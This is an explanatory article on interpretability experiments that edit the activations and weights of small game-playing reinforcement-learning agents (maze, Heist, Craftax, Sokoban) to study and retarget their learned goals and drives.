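The difference between these figures shows that the network uses the channels mainly to represent the cheese's position. The 11% suggests that they also carry a little other information, since otherwise the swap would have had no effect when the positions matched. The 40% is not a success rate for redirecting the mouse, because the same move can lead toward both the old and new positions.

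The researchers also measured the average change in the probabilities of all moves at every open square in 30 mazes. For comparison, they swapped 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese's position could change. The contrast is smaller than at the decision squares, and Mini and colleagues call it somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. But an average over the whole maze can hide a large change at a few important squares.

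### Adding and subtracting steering vectors

A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour without retraining it. To make a "cheese vector", Mini and colleagues ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then used it at every step of the mouse's journey:

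new activations = original activations + α × cheese vector

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. The researchers computed the vector at the starting square, so subtracting it there gives the activations for a maze without cheese. The original activations are different elsewhere in the maze, so the result there is not obvious in advance.

Subtracting the vector made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse still navigated well, so general damage to the network does not explain the change. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made its movements incoherent.

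Adding the vector, with α at +1, did not make the mouse seek cheese more. If the vector had represented the strength of a desire for cheese, adding it should have had some effect, at least in mazes where the mouse was undecided. However, Turner found that adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze for another network, which was trained with a 6×6 block.

Turner also made a "top-right vector" by opening a path to a maze's extreme top-right square and subtracting the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. In some mazes, the mouse normally settles in a dead end well below the corner, but with the vector added, it went all the way up. A vector from one maze often worked in another, although vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the mouse to the middle of a large one. Adding very large multiples of the vector ruined the mouse's navigation.

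Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. Turner writes that he does not know why. One possibility is that the vector represents an open path to the extreme corner. In a maze without such a path, subtracting the vector would remove nothing, and the mouse would keep its general tendency to go up and right.

Turner also applied both vectors at once. When he subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The two attractions are therefore separate enough for researchers to change both at the same time. However, they could only weaken the attraction to cheese and strengthen the attraction to the corner. Weakening the attraction to the corner would have been more useful for retargeting, but that edit failed.

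### Retargeting the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues then tried to choose the mouse's destination. They picked a square in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55's grid and set that activation to +5.5. The channel's normal value at the cheese is about 0.6. They left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often went to the chosen square, and in several mazes it went there instead of to the real cheese, but in other mazes the edit did not redirect it.

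To measure their control over the mouse, the researchers used the probability of each correct move, p₁ to pₜ, along the shortest route from the start to the target:

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The score is a kind of average probability per step, so it does not fall just because a route is long. The researchers targeted every open square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

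If each correct move on a five-step route had a probability equal to the score, the mouse would make all five in a row 11% of the time with a score of 0.647 and 16% of the time with a score of 0.695. It might still reach its target after a pause or a wrong turn, which the score does not count, so a score of 0.647 should not be read as a 65% chance of arriving.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The 11 channels are therefore not the only part of the network that draws the mouse to cheese.

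Control also depended on where the target was. The average score was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top-right corner, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route. The edit raised the score at every distance, but far from the route its effect was often too weak to bring the mouse to the target.

The researchers had removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements, so the edited target's most likely competitor was the attraction to the corner. It is less clear how well an edited target competes with real cheese, because the only evidence is individual examples.

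The fall in control has other possible causes. Squares 25 steps off the route exist only in larger mazes, where the edits worked less well on average. The response to cheese may also be weaker in places where cheese never appeared in training. When the researchers swapped in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right. The mouse also often ignores real cheese in distant places. An imposed target that works through the cheese channels would have the same weakness even if nothing competed with it.

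An experimenter could separate these explanations by weakening the mouse's attraction to the corner and then retargeting the mouse again. Subtracting the top-right vector did not help with this. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* comes closer, with an edit to a later layer.

### One signal for two destinations

That study compared two mazes that differed by one wall. In one the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese, and in the other it had to go right. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Across many mazes, a high total in this channel made the mouse go up, and a high total in channel 73 made it go right.

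These channels reliably pointed to the cheese in mazes that resembled training, but often pointed to the corner in other mazes. The figures below are for decision squares where channel 73 had a high total.

| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes right | Mouse goes right and the cheese is that way |
|---|---|---|
| Top-right 5×5 block | 98% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 98% | 33% |

The later layers responded to the channel in the same way whether or not its activity matched the cheese's location.

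The study then tested 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is causal evidence that a push suited to the cheese's old location keeps the mouse from cheese elsewhere. The same push would probably hinder the mouse if an edit gave it a target in the bottom-right area, although the study did not combine the two edits.

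*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* proposes that many components each push for a particular action and that the last layers add up the pushes. This resembles the calculation for the agent at the junction, where a planner and a drive both contributed to the scores. But in the maze network, the same component can push towards the cheese in one maze and towards the corner in another, so deleting channel 121 would remove useful guidance as well as harmful guidance. In 3.5% of the test mazes, the original network found the cheese and the edited one did not, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

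The pushes are also spread widely across the network. In the study, setting 16 important channels to zero in one maze changed the mouse's behaviour a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

### Is either attraction a habit?

Editing channel 55 changed where the mouse went, but this does not show that the edit changed a goal. If we compare the mouse to the rat with two levers, channel 55 seems more like the rat's knowledge of which lever yields pellets than how much it values pellets. Setting one of the channel's activations to +5.5 may be like convincing the rat that the pellets now come from the other lever.

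A reader of the team's first post asked why the channel should count as part of a motivation when it might simply encode where the cheese is. The researchers replied that any motivation in a network must be made of ordinary computations like this one, and that the channel belongs to a circuit that draws the mouse to a place. They also thought that different cheese-tracking channels encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of location would not do.

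The answer is reasonable as a definition, but the objection matters for retargeting, because changing where an agent represents the cheese as being can redirect it only while cheese attracts it. The reader expected that such edits would not reliably control an agent that made complicated plans, and one of the researchers agreed.

Location information is also easy to find in networks of this kind, so finding it reveals little about an agent's goals. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes simple classifiers trained to detect, from a later maze agent's activations, whether one particular square contained cheese. They were almost perfect even at the first layer, where the network has barely begun to process the picture.

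It is similarly unclear whether subtracting the cheese vector removes the mouse's desire for cheese, which would be close to devaluation, or only hides the cheese. The team's first post presented the subtraction as a way to reduce cheese-seeking, and stressed that the edited mouse did not always behave as if the cheese were invisible. The appendix to the later paper leans toward the second interpretation, saying that the subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at a particular location.

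The evidence favours the appendix. Subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese in two of the three mazes it shows, but not in the third. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze, whereas a general loss of desire would have affected cheese anywhere. If subtracting the vector hides the cheese, that would also explain why adding it did nothing, since the network was already detecting the cheese. So the experiment is more like covering up a rat's pellets than making the rat sick of them.

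The mouse's pursuit of cheese is clearly not a fixed sequence of movements, because it finds its way round walls to cheese in positions and mazes that it never met in training. But going round walls is weak evidence of planning here, because the network practised on 100,000 mazes in which every success required it. The network could have learned a complicated reflex that turns the whole picture, walls included, into a good next move without comparing possible futures. Neither the behaviour nor the edits rule this out.

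A devaluation test would help show whether the mouse is following a drive or a plan, but the team did not run one, and it is hard to see how they could with this network. Its weights are frozen and it has no memory, so it could not carry the experience of worthless cheese into its next maze. If the mouse kept going to the cheese, that would therefore not show which one it was following.

The attraction to the corner is a better candidate for a contextual drive, because it continues in mazes where the corner holds no reward and leads the mouse past visible cheese. But this attraction too could come from a planner that had learned the wrong goal.

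In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues tested whether a similar attraction depended on a stored value. Their training method produces one output that chooses actions and another, called the critic, that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent that followed the critic's values would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this one kept moving right in all 114 cases. The agent's tendency to move right had helped earn the rewards from which the critic learned, but it did not depend on the critic's estimate of where reward lay.

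## An agent that keeps collecting keys in the order it was trained on

In the game Heist, an agent must fetch up to three keys in a fixed order before it can reach a gem. A master's thesis project at the University of Cape Town trained an agent on this game, then put it in a maze where nothing was locked. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it nearly always went for the first key in the old order.

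Heist belongs to Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says the player has to steal a gem hidden behind coloured locks in a maze. Each key opens only locks of its own colour, and the top-right corner of the screen shows which keys the player holds. *EnvGen* (2024) adds that the player has to open the locks in order and scores only by stealing the gem. Keys are therefore useful only for reaching the gem.

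In the Cape Town project, the key order was always blue, green, red. Some levels had fewer keys, and some had only the gem. The network had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the one that steered the mouse to cheese. After about 800 million moves on an unlimited supply of levels, it had mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

### Blue first, with nothing locked

The test maze was a cross with four arms. Each arm held one item (a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem), and there were no locks. The agent collected the blue key first about 93% of the time. An agent choosing at random would have done so 25% of the time.

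Following this order reduces the discounted value of the gem. Suppose the agent starts at the centre, each arm is five squares long, the gem is worth 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Walking straight to the gem takes 5 steps and is worth 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5. Fetching all three keys first takes 35 steps, which reduces the value to 7.0. The 93% figure is for the first item only. If the agent also kept to the order 93% of the time at each of its next two choices, it would complete the whole sequence in about 80% of trials.

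A network of this design has no memory and works only from the current picture, so it learned something closer to a list of priorities: go to the blue key if there is one, otherwise to the green, and so on. Each key on the screen would then be a cue for pursuing it. The behaviour resembles a practised sequence that has outlasted its purpose, like the key-press sequences that biased people's choices in Wagner's experiment, but those people's habits depended on the keys they had just pressed.

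The order may also be a sensible guess. In training, a key in the maze meant that a lock stood between the agent and the gem, so the agent had no occasion to learn that a key could be useless. Take a simpler maze with one key k steps away in one direction and the gem g steps away in another. If the agent goes to the gem and finds it locked, it has wasted the walk there and back. Fetching the key first is the quicker choice on average when the probability of a lock is greater than

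k / (g + k)

If the distances are equal, the agent should fetch the key when a lock is more likely than not. If every key in training had its lock, an agent that could not tell whether the gem was locked would be right to fetch the key.

The picture showed no locks, which weakens this defence, because an agent that planned a route from what was on the screen would have had nothing to guess about. Varying the distances would help to tell the explanations apart. If the gem is 1 step away and the key 19, fetching the key makes sense only if a lock is more than 95% likely, so an agent that was at all unsure should take the gem. An agent with a fixed priority would fetch the key anyway. The Cape Town team concluded that the agent does not select targets by efficiency, which favours the fixed priority, although an agent that was very confident there was a lock would behave the same way.

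The test also differs from outcome devaluation, because the gem kept its value and only the keys' usefulness changed. It is closer to the experiments in which pressing a key stopped being the best way to earn a reward.

### Other agents that collect too much

Langosco and colleagues had already found something similar in a game they adapted from Heist. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. The test reversed this ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

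Occasionally the agent tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, and spent the rest of the game doing this while a chest remained unopened. This looks like a pull towards anything that resembles a key, though a planner that mistook the display for part of the maze could do the same.

However, collecting spare keys is not always a mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used a version of the same game, point out that a short detour for several keys can be worthwhile if it lets the agent open the chests after the next one sooner. The behaviour is clear evidence of a wrong goal only when the detours are too long or the agent collects more keys than it can use.

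An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* supports the idea that narrow training causes this behavior. Agents collected apples and could pick up shields, which protected them from monsters. A shield and a monster destroyed each other on contact, so shields were useless once the monsters were gone. In 200-step games, agents trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games encountered situations without monsters during training, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games. By analogy, a Heist agent trained on some unlocked mazes that contained keys might have learned to ignore the keys in those mazes.

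### One set of channels for every item

The mouse network had separate channels for cheese. The Cape Town team looked for channels like these for each key and for the gem, using a T-shaped maze with one item at the end of an arm. They recorded a single walk through the maze and, at every step, showed the network four versions of the image that differed only in the item. The same channels responded to all four items, but at different average strengths.

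These averages rose and fell together during the walk whichever item was present, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later convolutional layers. High correlations are unsurprising because the four pictures are identical except for the item. The consistent gap between the items' averages is more informative, because it means the strength of a channel's activity could indicate which item the agent is pursuing.

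The team then followed the channels through whole games and found a pattern it calls spatial gating. At the start of a game, large areas of a channel's grid had strongly negative activations along the corridors that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an item, the activations around it rose to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation went from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end.

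The sharing is only partial. In the first layer, some channels detect particular items with over 90% accuracy: five detect blue keys, five red keys and three the gem. Later layers combine this information. A simple classifier identified the current target from the second layer tested 97% of the time. This does not show that the network has a separate record of its goal, because the current target is the first item in the order that is still in the maze, and the picture shows which items remain.

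The channels might also have seemed shared only because the network mixed together separate signals for each item. To check, the team trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express activations as a larger number of parts, each intended to have a single meaning. Like the original channels, many of these parts could redirect the agent to more than one item, depending on how strongly the team activated them. This is good evidence that the sharing is real, although a different method might still find separate parts.

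### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the strength of activity indicates the target, then changing the strength everywhere should change the target. The team added a single number, the offset, to every activation in a layer:

new activation = original activation + offset

This method is cruder than a steering vector, which can change each activation by a different amount. The researchers tried a range of offsets in the cross-shaped maze and recorded which item the agent collected. The table gives the best results for several items and layers ("conv" means convolutional).

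| Layer | Item | Highest share of trials | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1a (first) | Gem | 50% | not given |
| conv2a (early) | Red key | 75% | +0.30 |
| conv2a (early) | Gem | 12% | +0.40 |
| conv4a (late) | Green key | 94% | +4.8 |
| conv4a (late) | Red key | 52% | −5.8 |
| conv4a (late) | Gem | 3% | not given |

The agent could still navigate after the edits, so they had not simply damaged it. At the most extreme offsets, though, it more often failed to collect anything.

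Spatial gating explains the switch to the green key. Activations rise as the agent collects items, so adding 4.8 makes the late layer resemble its state after the blue key is gone, when the green key comes next. Larger positive offsets should therefore switch the agent to the red key and then to the gem. In that layer, however, a negative offset worked best for the red key, and offsets had almost no effect on the gem. The team suspects some kind of wraparound but cannot explain the result.

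The gem matters most for retargeting because it was the only item that ever earned a reward. Editing a late layer almost never made the agent go to the gem first. The team suggests that editing the first layer works better because the network has not yet combined the items into an order. The edit may also interfere with how the agent detects keys. An agent that did not notice the keys would go to the gem, as it had learned to do in levels without keys, and its priorities would be unchanged. Subtracting the cheese vector raised the same problem, since it may only have hidden the cheese from the agent.

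The team also could not predict which offset would lead the agent to which item. Wentworth's proposal requires knowing what to write into the network, but the best available method here was to try many values and see what the agent did. This method could also only direct the agent to targets it had pursued in training.

### Erasing places from the agent's map

Clamping, which means holding activations at a fixed value, gave the most reliable control. The team set the activations to zero in the parts of the grid that matched three of the maze's four arms. The maze did not change, and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm in every trial.

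They then shuffled the items between the arms. The agent still avoided the clamped areas whatever they contained, so the edit had acted on places rather than particular items. Clamping 13 of the 32 channels was enough to do this every time. Leaving out one of the 13 could reduce the success rate by up to 25%.

This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the offsets are, because zero is a normal value for these channels. In a related experiment, the team changed one channel at one position and found that most successful redirections needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Values that high can act through connections that the network never uses in ordinary play.

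The result also helps to interpret the negative activations, which the team describes both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing goals that come later in the order. If they suppressed later goals, setting them to zero should have drawn the agent towards those goals. It had the opposite effect, which favours the idea that they mark places to visit.

Clamping succeeded where the edit to the mouse's channel 55 often fell short, possibly because clamping removed competing attractions. It removed three of the four, including the blue key whenever its arm was clamped, and added no new target. The channel 55 edit added a target but left the attraction to the corner in place. Weakening the other attractions may be an easier way to direct an agent to a chosen target than strengthening the target itself.

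But the edit did not change the agent's order of priorities. The agent went to the remaining arm because nothing else seemed worth visiting, so someone would have to find the unwanted items in each new maze and clamp the areas around them. In a maze that isn't a simple cross, the only route to the gem might run past the blue key, and clamping that stretch of corridor might turn the agent away from the gem as well.

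### Deleting a drive that shares its channels

Suppose a developer wants to remove the attraction to the blue key and leave the rest of the agent intact. In the mouse network, subtracting one vector could make the mouse ignore cheese and still navigate well. But in the Heist network, the channels that lead the agent to the blue key also lead it to the green key, the red key and the gem.

In a made-up example, one shared signal is at −12 when the blue key is next, −8 for green, −4 for red and 0 for the gem. Switching the signal off sets it to 0 permanently, which removes the attraction to the blue key but also leaves the agent unable to fetch any key when a lock is in the way. To delete only the blue-key drive, the developer would have to change how later layers respond when the signal is near −12 without changing their response to the other values. The offsets showed that the real network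 is messier than this.

The developer could instead disable the blue-key detectors in the first layer, where items do have their own channels. The agent might then ignore blue keys, but it would get stuck in any level with a blue lock. A drive that is useful in one context and harmful in another needs an edit that depends on the context, and the network may have no separate part that a developer can switch off.

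Using one system for every item makes a drive hard to delete, but it can also make the drive easy to redirect towards another familiar target. For example, a single offset can switch the agent's target from blue to green without harming its navigation.

It is unclear how common such sharing is. The Cape Town team studied one small network in one game and took most of their results from a single saved copy. Spatial gating also appeared in copies from other stages of training, but the details of individual channels changed. A larger network might have room for separate channels. The team thinks having several targets may encourage sharing, which would explain the contrast with the mouse, but the two networks also differed in size.

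### Training the order away

If nobody can cut the old priority out, further training might replace it. Brown and Young, whose maze agents stayed attracted to features of their first target after training on a second, offer a model of why this could fail. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, such as its colour and shape. Training raises the values of the target's features until the object reaches a fixed level, T, and then stops. If a target has two features that are equally easy to learn, each one's value changes as follows:

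new feature value = old feature value + (T − V) / 2

Here V is the value of the whole object before training. Suppose T is 4 and all features start at 0. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| | After the red cross | After the black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 2 | 2 |
| Value of cross shape | 2 | 3 |
| Value of black | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross in total | 4 | 5 |
| Black cross in total | 2 | 4 |

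The agent already values crosses, so it needs to learn little about black. If it had trained only on the black cross, the value of black would have reached 2. Nothing lowers the value of red, and the cross shape gains value, which raises the value of both objects. This agent would pick the old target over the new one 73% of the time under Brown and Young's choice formula.

In Brown and Young's real agents, too, shared features grew stronger, and new features gained less value when the agent already valued another feature of the target. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Across all the agents, though, a version of the model that ignored the order predicted behaviour almost as well. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence, and all the agents used the same type of network.

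Heist keys, like the two crosses, have the same shape and differ in colour. If a developer retrained the agent on levels that contained only a green key, then according to the model, the agent might still prefer a blue key when one appeared. To remove that preference, retraining would have to include the blue key in the maze and make the agent lose reward by fetching it.

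## A Craftax agent with redirectable reflexes but no search to redirect

The Cape Town team could switch the Heist agent between items it had already learned to fetch, but they found no place in the network where they could set an arbitrary new target. Thomas Bush looked for such a place in an agent that plays Craftax, a survival and crafting game. His write-up of this preliminary work, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, describes one method that failed and another that made the agent hunt cows or craft torches. The second method worked only after Bush retrained a copy of the agent to do the same thing.

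### A game that might reward planning

In Craftax, the player gathers materials, crafts tools, fights monsters and has to keep eating, drinking and sleeping. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes nine floors, connected by ladders, and 65 achievements, each worth 1 to 8 points the first time the player completes it in a game. One of the designers needed about five hours of play to complete them all in a single run. The designers say that solving the game takes long-term planning and memory.

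Bush had already helped to find planning in the agent that plays Sokoban, but he considers retargeting infeasible in that game. Craftax seemed more promising. It has no single end goal, and many of its tasks depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Nearly all the tasks also use the same navigation, combat and survival skills, so an agent could use one general planner for all of them.

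The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights. Bush trained it on reward alone for a billion steps. Unlike the maze and Heist networks, it takes in recent observations, so it has some memory. Each observation is a list of numbers describing the nearby squares and the player's inventory and condition. Bush followed Gautier's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, whose agent had reached the third floor, further than any method in the original Craftax paper.

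An agent like this is still far from mastering the game. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of transformer, and its average score rose from 36.6 after about a billion steps to 41.9 after two billion, with the achievements on the deepest floors still out of reach. Bush's agent therefore probably had more to learn, and his results cannot show whether longer training would have produced a planner.

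### Probes and the raw observation

If the agent pursued one goal at a time, its activations might contain a record of that goal, and overwriting the record might change its behaviour for a long stretch of the game. To look for such a record, Bush trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that guess a label from weighted sums of the activations. He trained them to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with.

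The probes on the agent's activations were highly accurate, but no more accurate than baseline probes Bush trained on the raw observation.

The baseline matters because a player's next step in Craftax is often obvious. An agent standing beside a crafting table with wood and no pickaxe will probably make a pickaxe. The network computes its activations from the observation, so a probe can recover the wood, the table and the missing pickaxe from those activations whether or not the network has a goal. As a hypothetical example, a probe on the activations might predict the next item correctly 90% of the time. If the baseline reaches only 60%, the network must have stored or computed something that the baseline could not extract, such as a decision several moves ago to look for iron. If the baseline also reaches 90%, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of such a decision.

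This comparison does not rule out a stored goal. An agent that always chose its goal from what was in view would have a predictable goal, but it might still store that goal. In the maze network, for example, the cheese's position is visible in the picture, yet the researchers redirected the mouse by overwriting the channels that track that position. Bush tested for a stored goal more directly by using the directions the probes had learned as steering vectors, and the agent did not pursue other goals.

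Steering can fail for other reasons, though. A probe may find a pattern that accompanies the goal but that the network doesn't use to choose actions. It also can't find a goal stored in a form that a weighted sum would miss. Bush's narrower conclusion, that the agent does not reason by representing these particular goals linearly, is safer.

### Copying a few changed weights

The agent's goals might instead be built into its weights, as connections that make some actions more attractive than others. To find such weights, Bush adapted a method from language model research. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) had used it in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* to find where a model stores a newly learned skill. They trained a model on a task, then copied some of its new weights into the original model. Copying about 0.01% of the weights recovered more than 95%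 of the trained model's performance.

Bush began by making a copy of the Craftax agent and training it for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example one that paid only for killing cows. During this retraining he heavily penalised changes to the weights, so the algorithm was in effect maximising

reward − λ × (sum of the absolute changes in all the weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. He then ranked the weights by how much they had changed, copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent and left the rest of that agent alone. The table shows the operation on four made-up weights, with the two most-changed ones copied.

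| Original agent | Retrained copy | Size of change | Original agent after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Bush did this with 12 rewards. Four were for killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons, four for gathering wood, stone, coal or iron, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. Some of these tasks take several steps. To make a torch, the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table, and it cannot mine coal without a stone pickaxe.

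He measured average reward over 1,000 games for each task. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) made the original agent do as well as the retrained one.

A very small edit can therefore redirect this agent, but its goals may not have been stored compactly before the edit. Penalising absolute changes to the weights tends to concentrate the change in a few of them. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained models on single tasks with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, they could not find a small set of weights that carried the skill until they added a similar penalty. They also found that choosing the most-changed weights worked poorly when they copied very few, and used a separate optimisation to choose better ones. Bush's simpler selection may have succeeded because his penalty was heavy.

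### Overlapping weights and combined goals

If the copied weights belong to a goal, retraining the agent for that goal should change the same weights each time. Bush retrained the agent five times on each reward, in different randomly generated worlds, and found significant overlap among the most-changed weights of all five copies. Chance cannot explain this overlap, because five random selections of 25,000 weights out of 5 million would share only about 0.00002 weights on average (5,000,000 × 0.005⁵).

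But random selection is a weak baseline. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared which weights changed when they trained the same language model more than once. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% by chance. When they changed the seed, the data and the training algorithm together, 59% of one run's changed weights also changed in the other, compared with 23% by chance. Some weights may be easier to change from a given starting point, whatever the training is for.

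Comparisons between different rewards are more informative. Bush found notable overlap here too, and more of it between tasks that need similar skills, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. If the changed weights depended only on the starting network, the overlap would not vary with how similar the tasks are. But the same-reward figures are for weights shared by all five copies, and the different-reward figures are for weights shared by two, so comparing them does not directly show how much of the overlap is specific to a goal.

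Bush also copied the weights for two rewards into the agent at once, averaging any weight that appeared in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both goals and kept much of the improvement on each. Panigrahi and colleagues got a similar result with groups of language tasks, where combining the separately found weights kept around 70% of the gains.

These results are evidence against a common goal slot, a single place in the network that holds the current goal. If there were such a slot, retraining for cows and retraining for coal should mostly change the same weights, to different values, and averaging the two might produce a muddled goal. Separate responses to cows and to coal would explain why the changed weights only partly overlap and why the combinations worked. A slot that could hold a mixture of goals would also allow the combinations, so the partial overlap is the stronger evidence.

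### Stronger reflexes or a changed evaluation

Bush interprets these results as evidence of goal-conditioned reflexes rather than long-range reasoning. On this reading, the agent already had a response to coal, and retraining for coal strengthened that response relative to its others.

In the junction example, raising one score was enough to reverse the agent's usual choice. Raising the score for approaching cows could work the same way here, without the agent predicting what happens after it reaches one. Once it is next to a cow, another learned response can take over. The same could be true of torches, because the original agent had already practised gathering wood, making pickaxes and mining coal.

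Bush found no signal for the active goal in the activations and changed the reflexes by editing the weights. Before that edit, some of the reflexes may therefore have been only contextual drives, rather than goal-conditioned ones.

Bush offers another reading, in which the copied weights compute how attractive each action is for a particular goal, and copying them changes how much that evaluation counts. He calls the results "inconclusive" on whether the agent has goal information of this kind. But he thinks any such evaluation is probably an immediate association rather than a result of long-term planning.

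Evidence from a simpler version of the game makes the evaluation reading plausible. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent without memory whose network also estimates the reward that will follow from each situation. They edited single features of an observation and recorded how the estimate changed. In 83% of 9,692 situations, a visible cow raised the estimate most when the agent was both starving and low on health. In 96% of 3,483 others, the estimate was highest when the agent had both a diamond in front of it and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it.

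Training on reward can therefore produce evaluations that depend on the agent's needs and tools. Naderi and colleagues describe this as an implicit world model, although a network could also learn directly that a cow is valuable to a hungry player, without simulating what happens when the player eats it. Their evidence concerns how the agent values situations, and an agent's actions need not follow those values. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept running past the place its own critic valued most.

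Neither reading implies that the agent has a search Bush could redirect, but the evidence that it has none is indirect. The probes found nothing extra, and the edits seem tied to particular tasks. A more direct test, which Bush does not report, would put the only cows across water and start the agent without stone. An agent that looked ahead would mine stone for a bridge, while one that merely responded to cows would stay at the shore. Even then, the experimenter would need to check that the agent had not learned to build bridges in response to water, since placing stone on water is useful in ordinary play.

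### Why copying weights is not retargeting a search

Retargeting, as Wentworth proposed it, needs no training on the new goal, and the same search could be reused for many goals. Bush's method copies weights from a version of the agent trained on the new goal. For each new goal, the developer must therefore write a reward and train a copy of the agent until it earns that reward.

The method also brings back the inner alignment problem, which retargeting was supposed to avoid. A copy retrained to kill cows might instead learn to head for grassland, where cows are common, and the developer would then transplant that tendency.

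On the other hand, retraining can weaken a drive that gets in the way, which editing a search's goal would not do. If stopping at every tree made the agent kill fewer cows, retraining would tend to reduce its attraction to trees. It would do little to remove a drive that barely reduced reward in the retraining games, and the penalty on changing weights would help preserve such a drive. Bush's scores compare the edited agent with the retrained one, so they could match even if both agents kept the same leftover drives.

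All 12 of his rewards were also for things useful in normal play. He writes that it is unclear how to use the method to make the agent pursue arbitrary goals. He suggests this may matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal people would want to set, but the Craftax experiments do not test that.

Designers can build an agent to accept different goals from the start, but this is of little use if the agent lacks the skills to reach them. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports an agent trained on a fixed list of goals in the simpler version of Craftax. After a billion steps, it succeeded every time when asked for one piece of wood and 91% of the time for a stone pickaxe, but never for an iron pickaxe.

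*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) describes an agent that can be given new goals. The agent is ordinary program code, written by AI coding agents. It works through a list of rules in order of priority and follows the first one that applies. To set a new goal, a separate program writes a rule for it, inserts the rule at a fixed place in the list and switches off the rules that pursued the old goal of reaching the bottom floor. On 48 unfamiliar tasks, such as visiting one floor, returning to the surface and collecting six pieces of coal, the agent succeeded 71% of the time. The original program, which headed for the bottom floor whatever the task, succeeded 32% of the time because its route happened to satisfy some of the tasks.

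Gallego's slot for the new goal has lower priority than the program's rules for survival and combat, which stay in force whatever the goal is. If a survival rule and the new goal call for different actions, the program follows the survival rule. This order is deliberate, and anyone can see it by reading the program's list of rules. A trained network has no such list, so a developer who gave it a new goal would have to experiment to find out which of its old responses still took priority.

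## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

Researchers found a search process in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, whereas *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports none that Bush could redirect in Craftax. The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone and had no built-in planner. The researchers can read its plans, change them and explain much of how the network constructs them. Their edits changed how the agent solved a puzzle, but none gave it a different goal.

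### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player moves around an eight-by-eight grid of walls and floor and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, for example by trapping a box in a corner or by blocking a corridor the player needs to enter.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network that most of this work uses. It has three layers of 32 channels, each laid out like the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. It is also recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. Nothing in the design makes it simulate moves. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unfamiliar levels, while an agent designed to simulate futures solved 84%.

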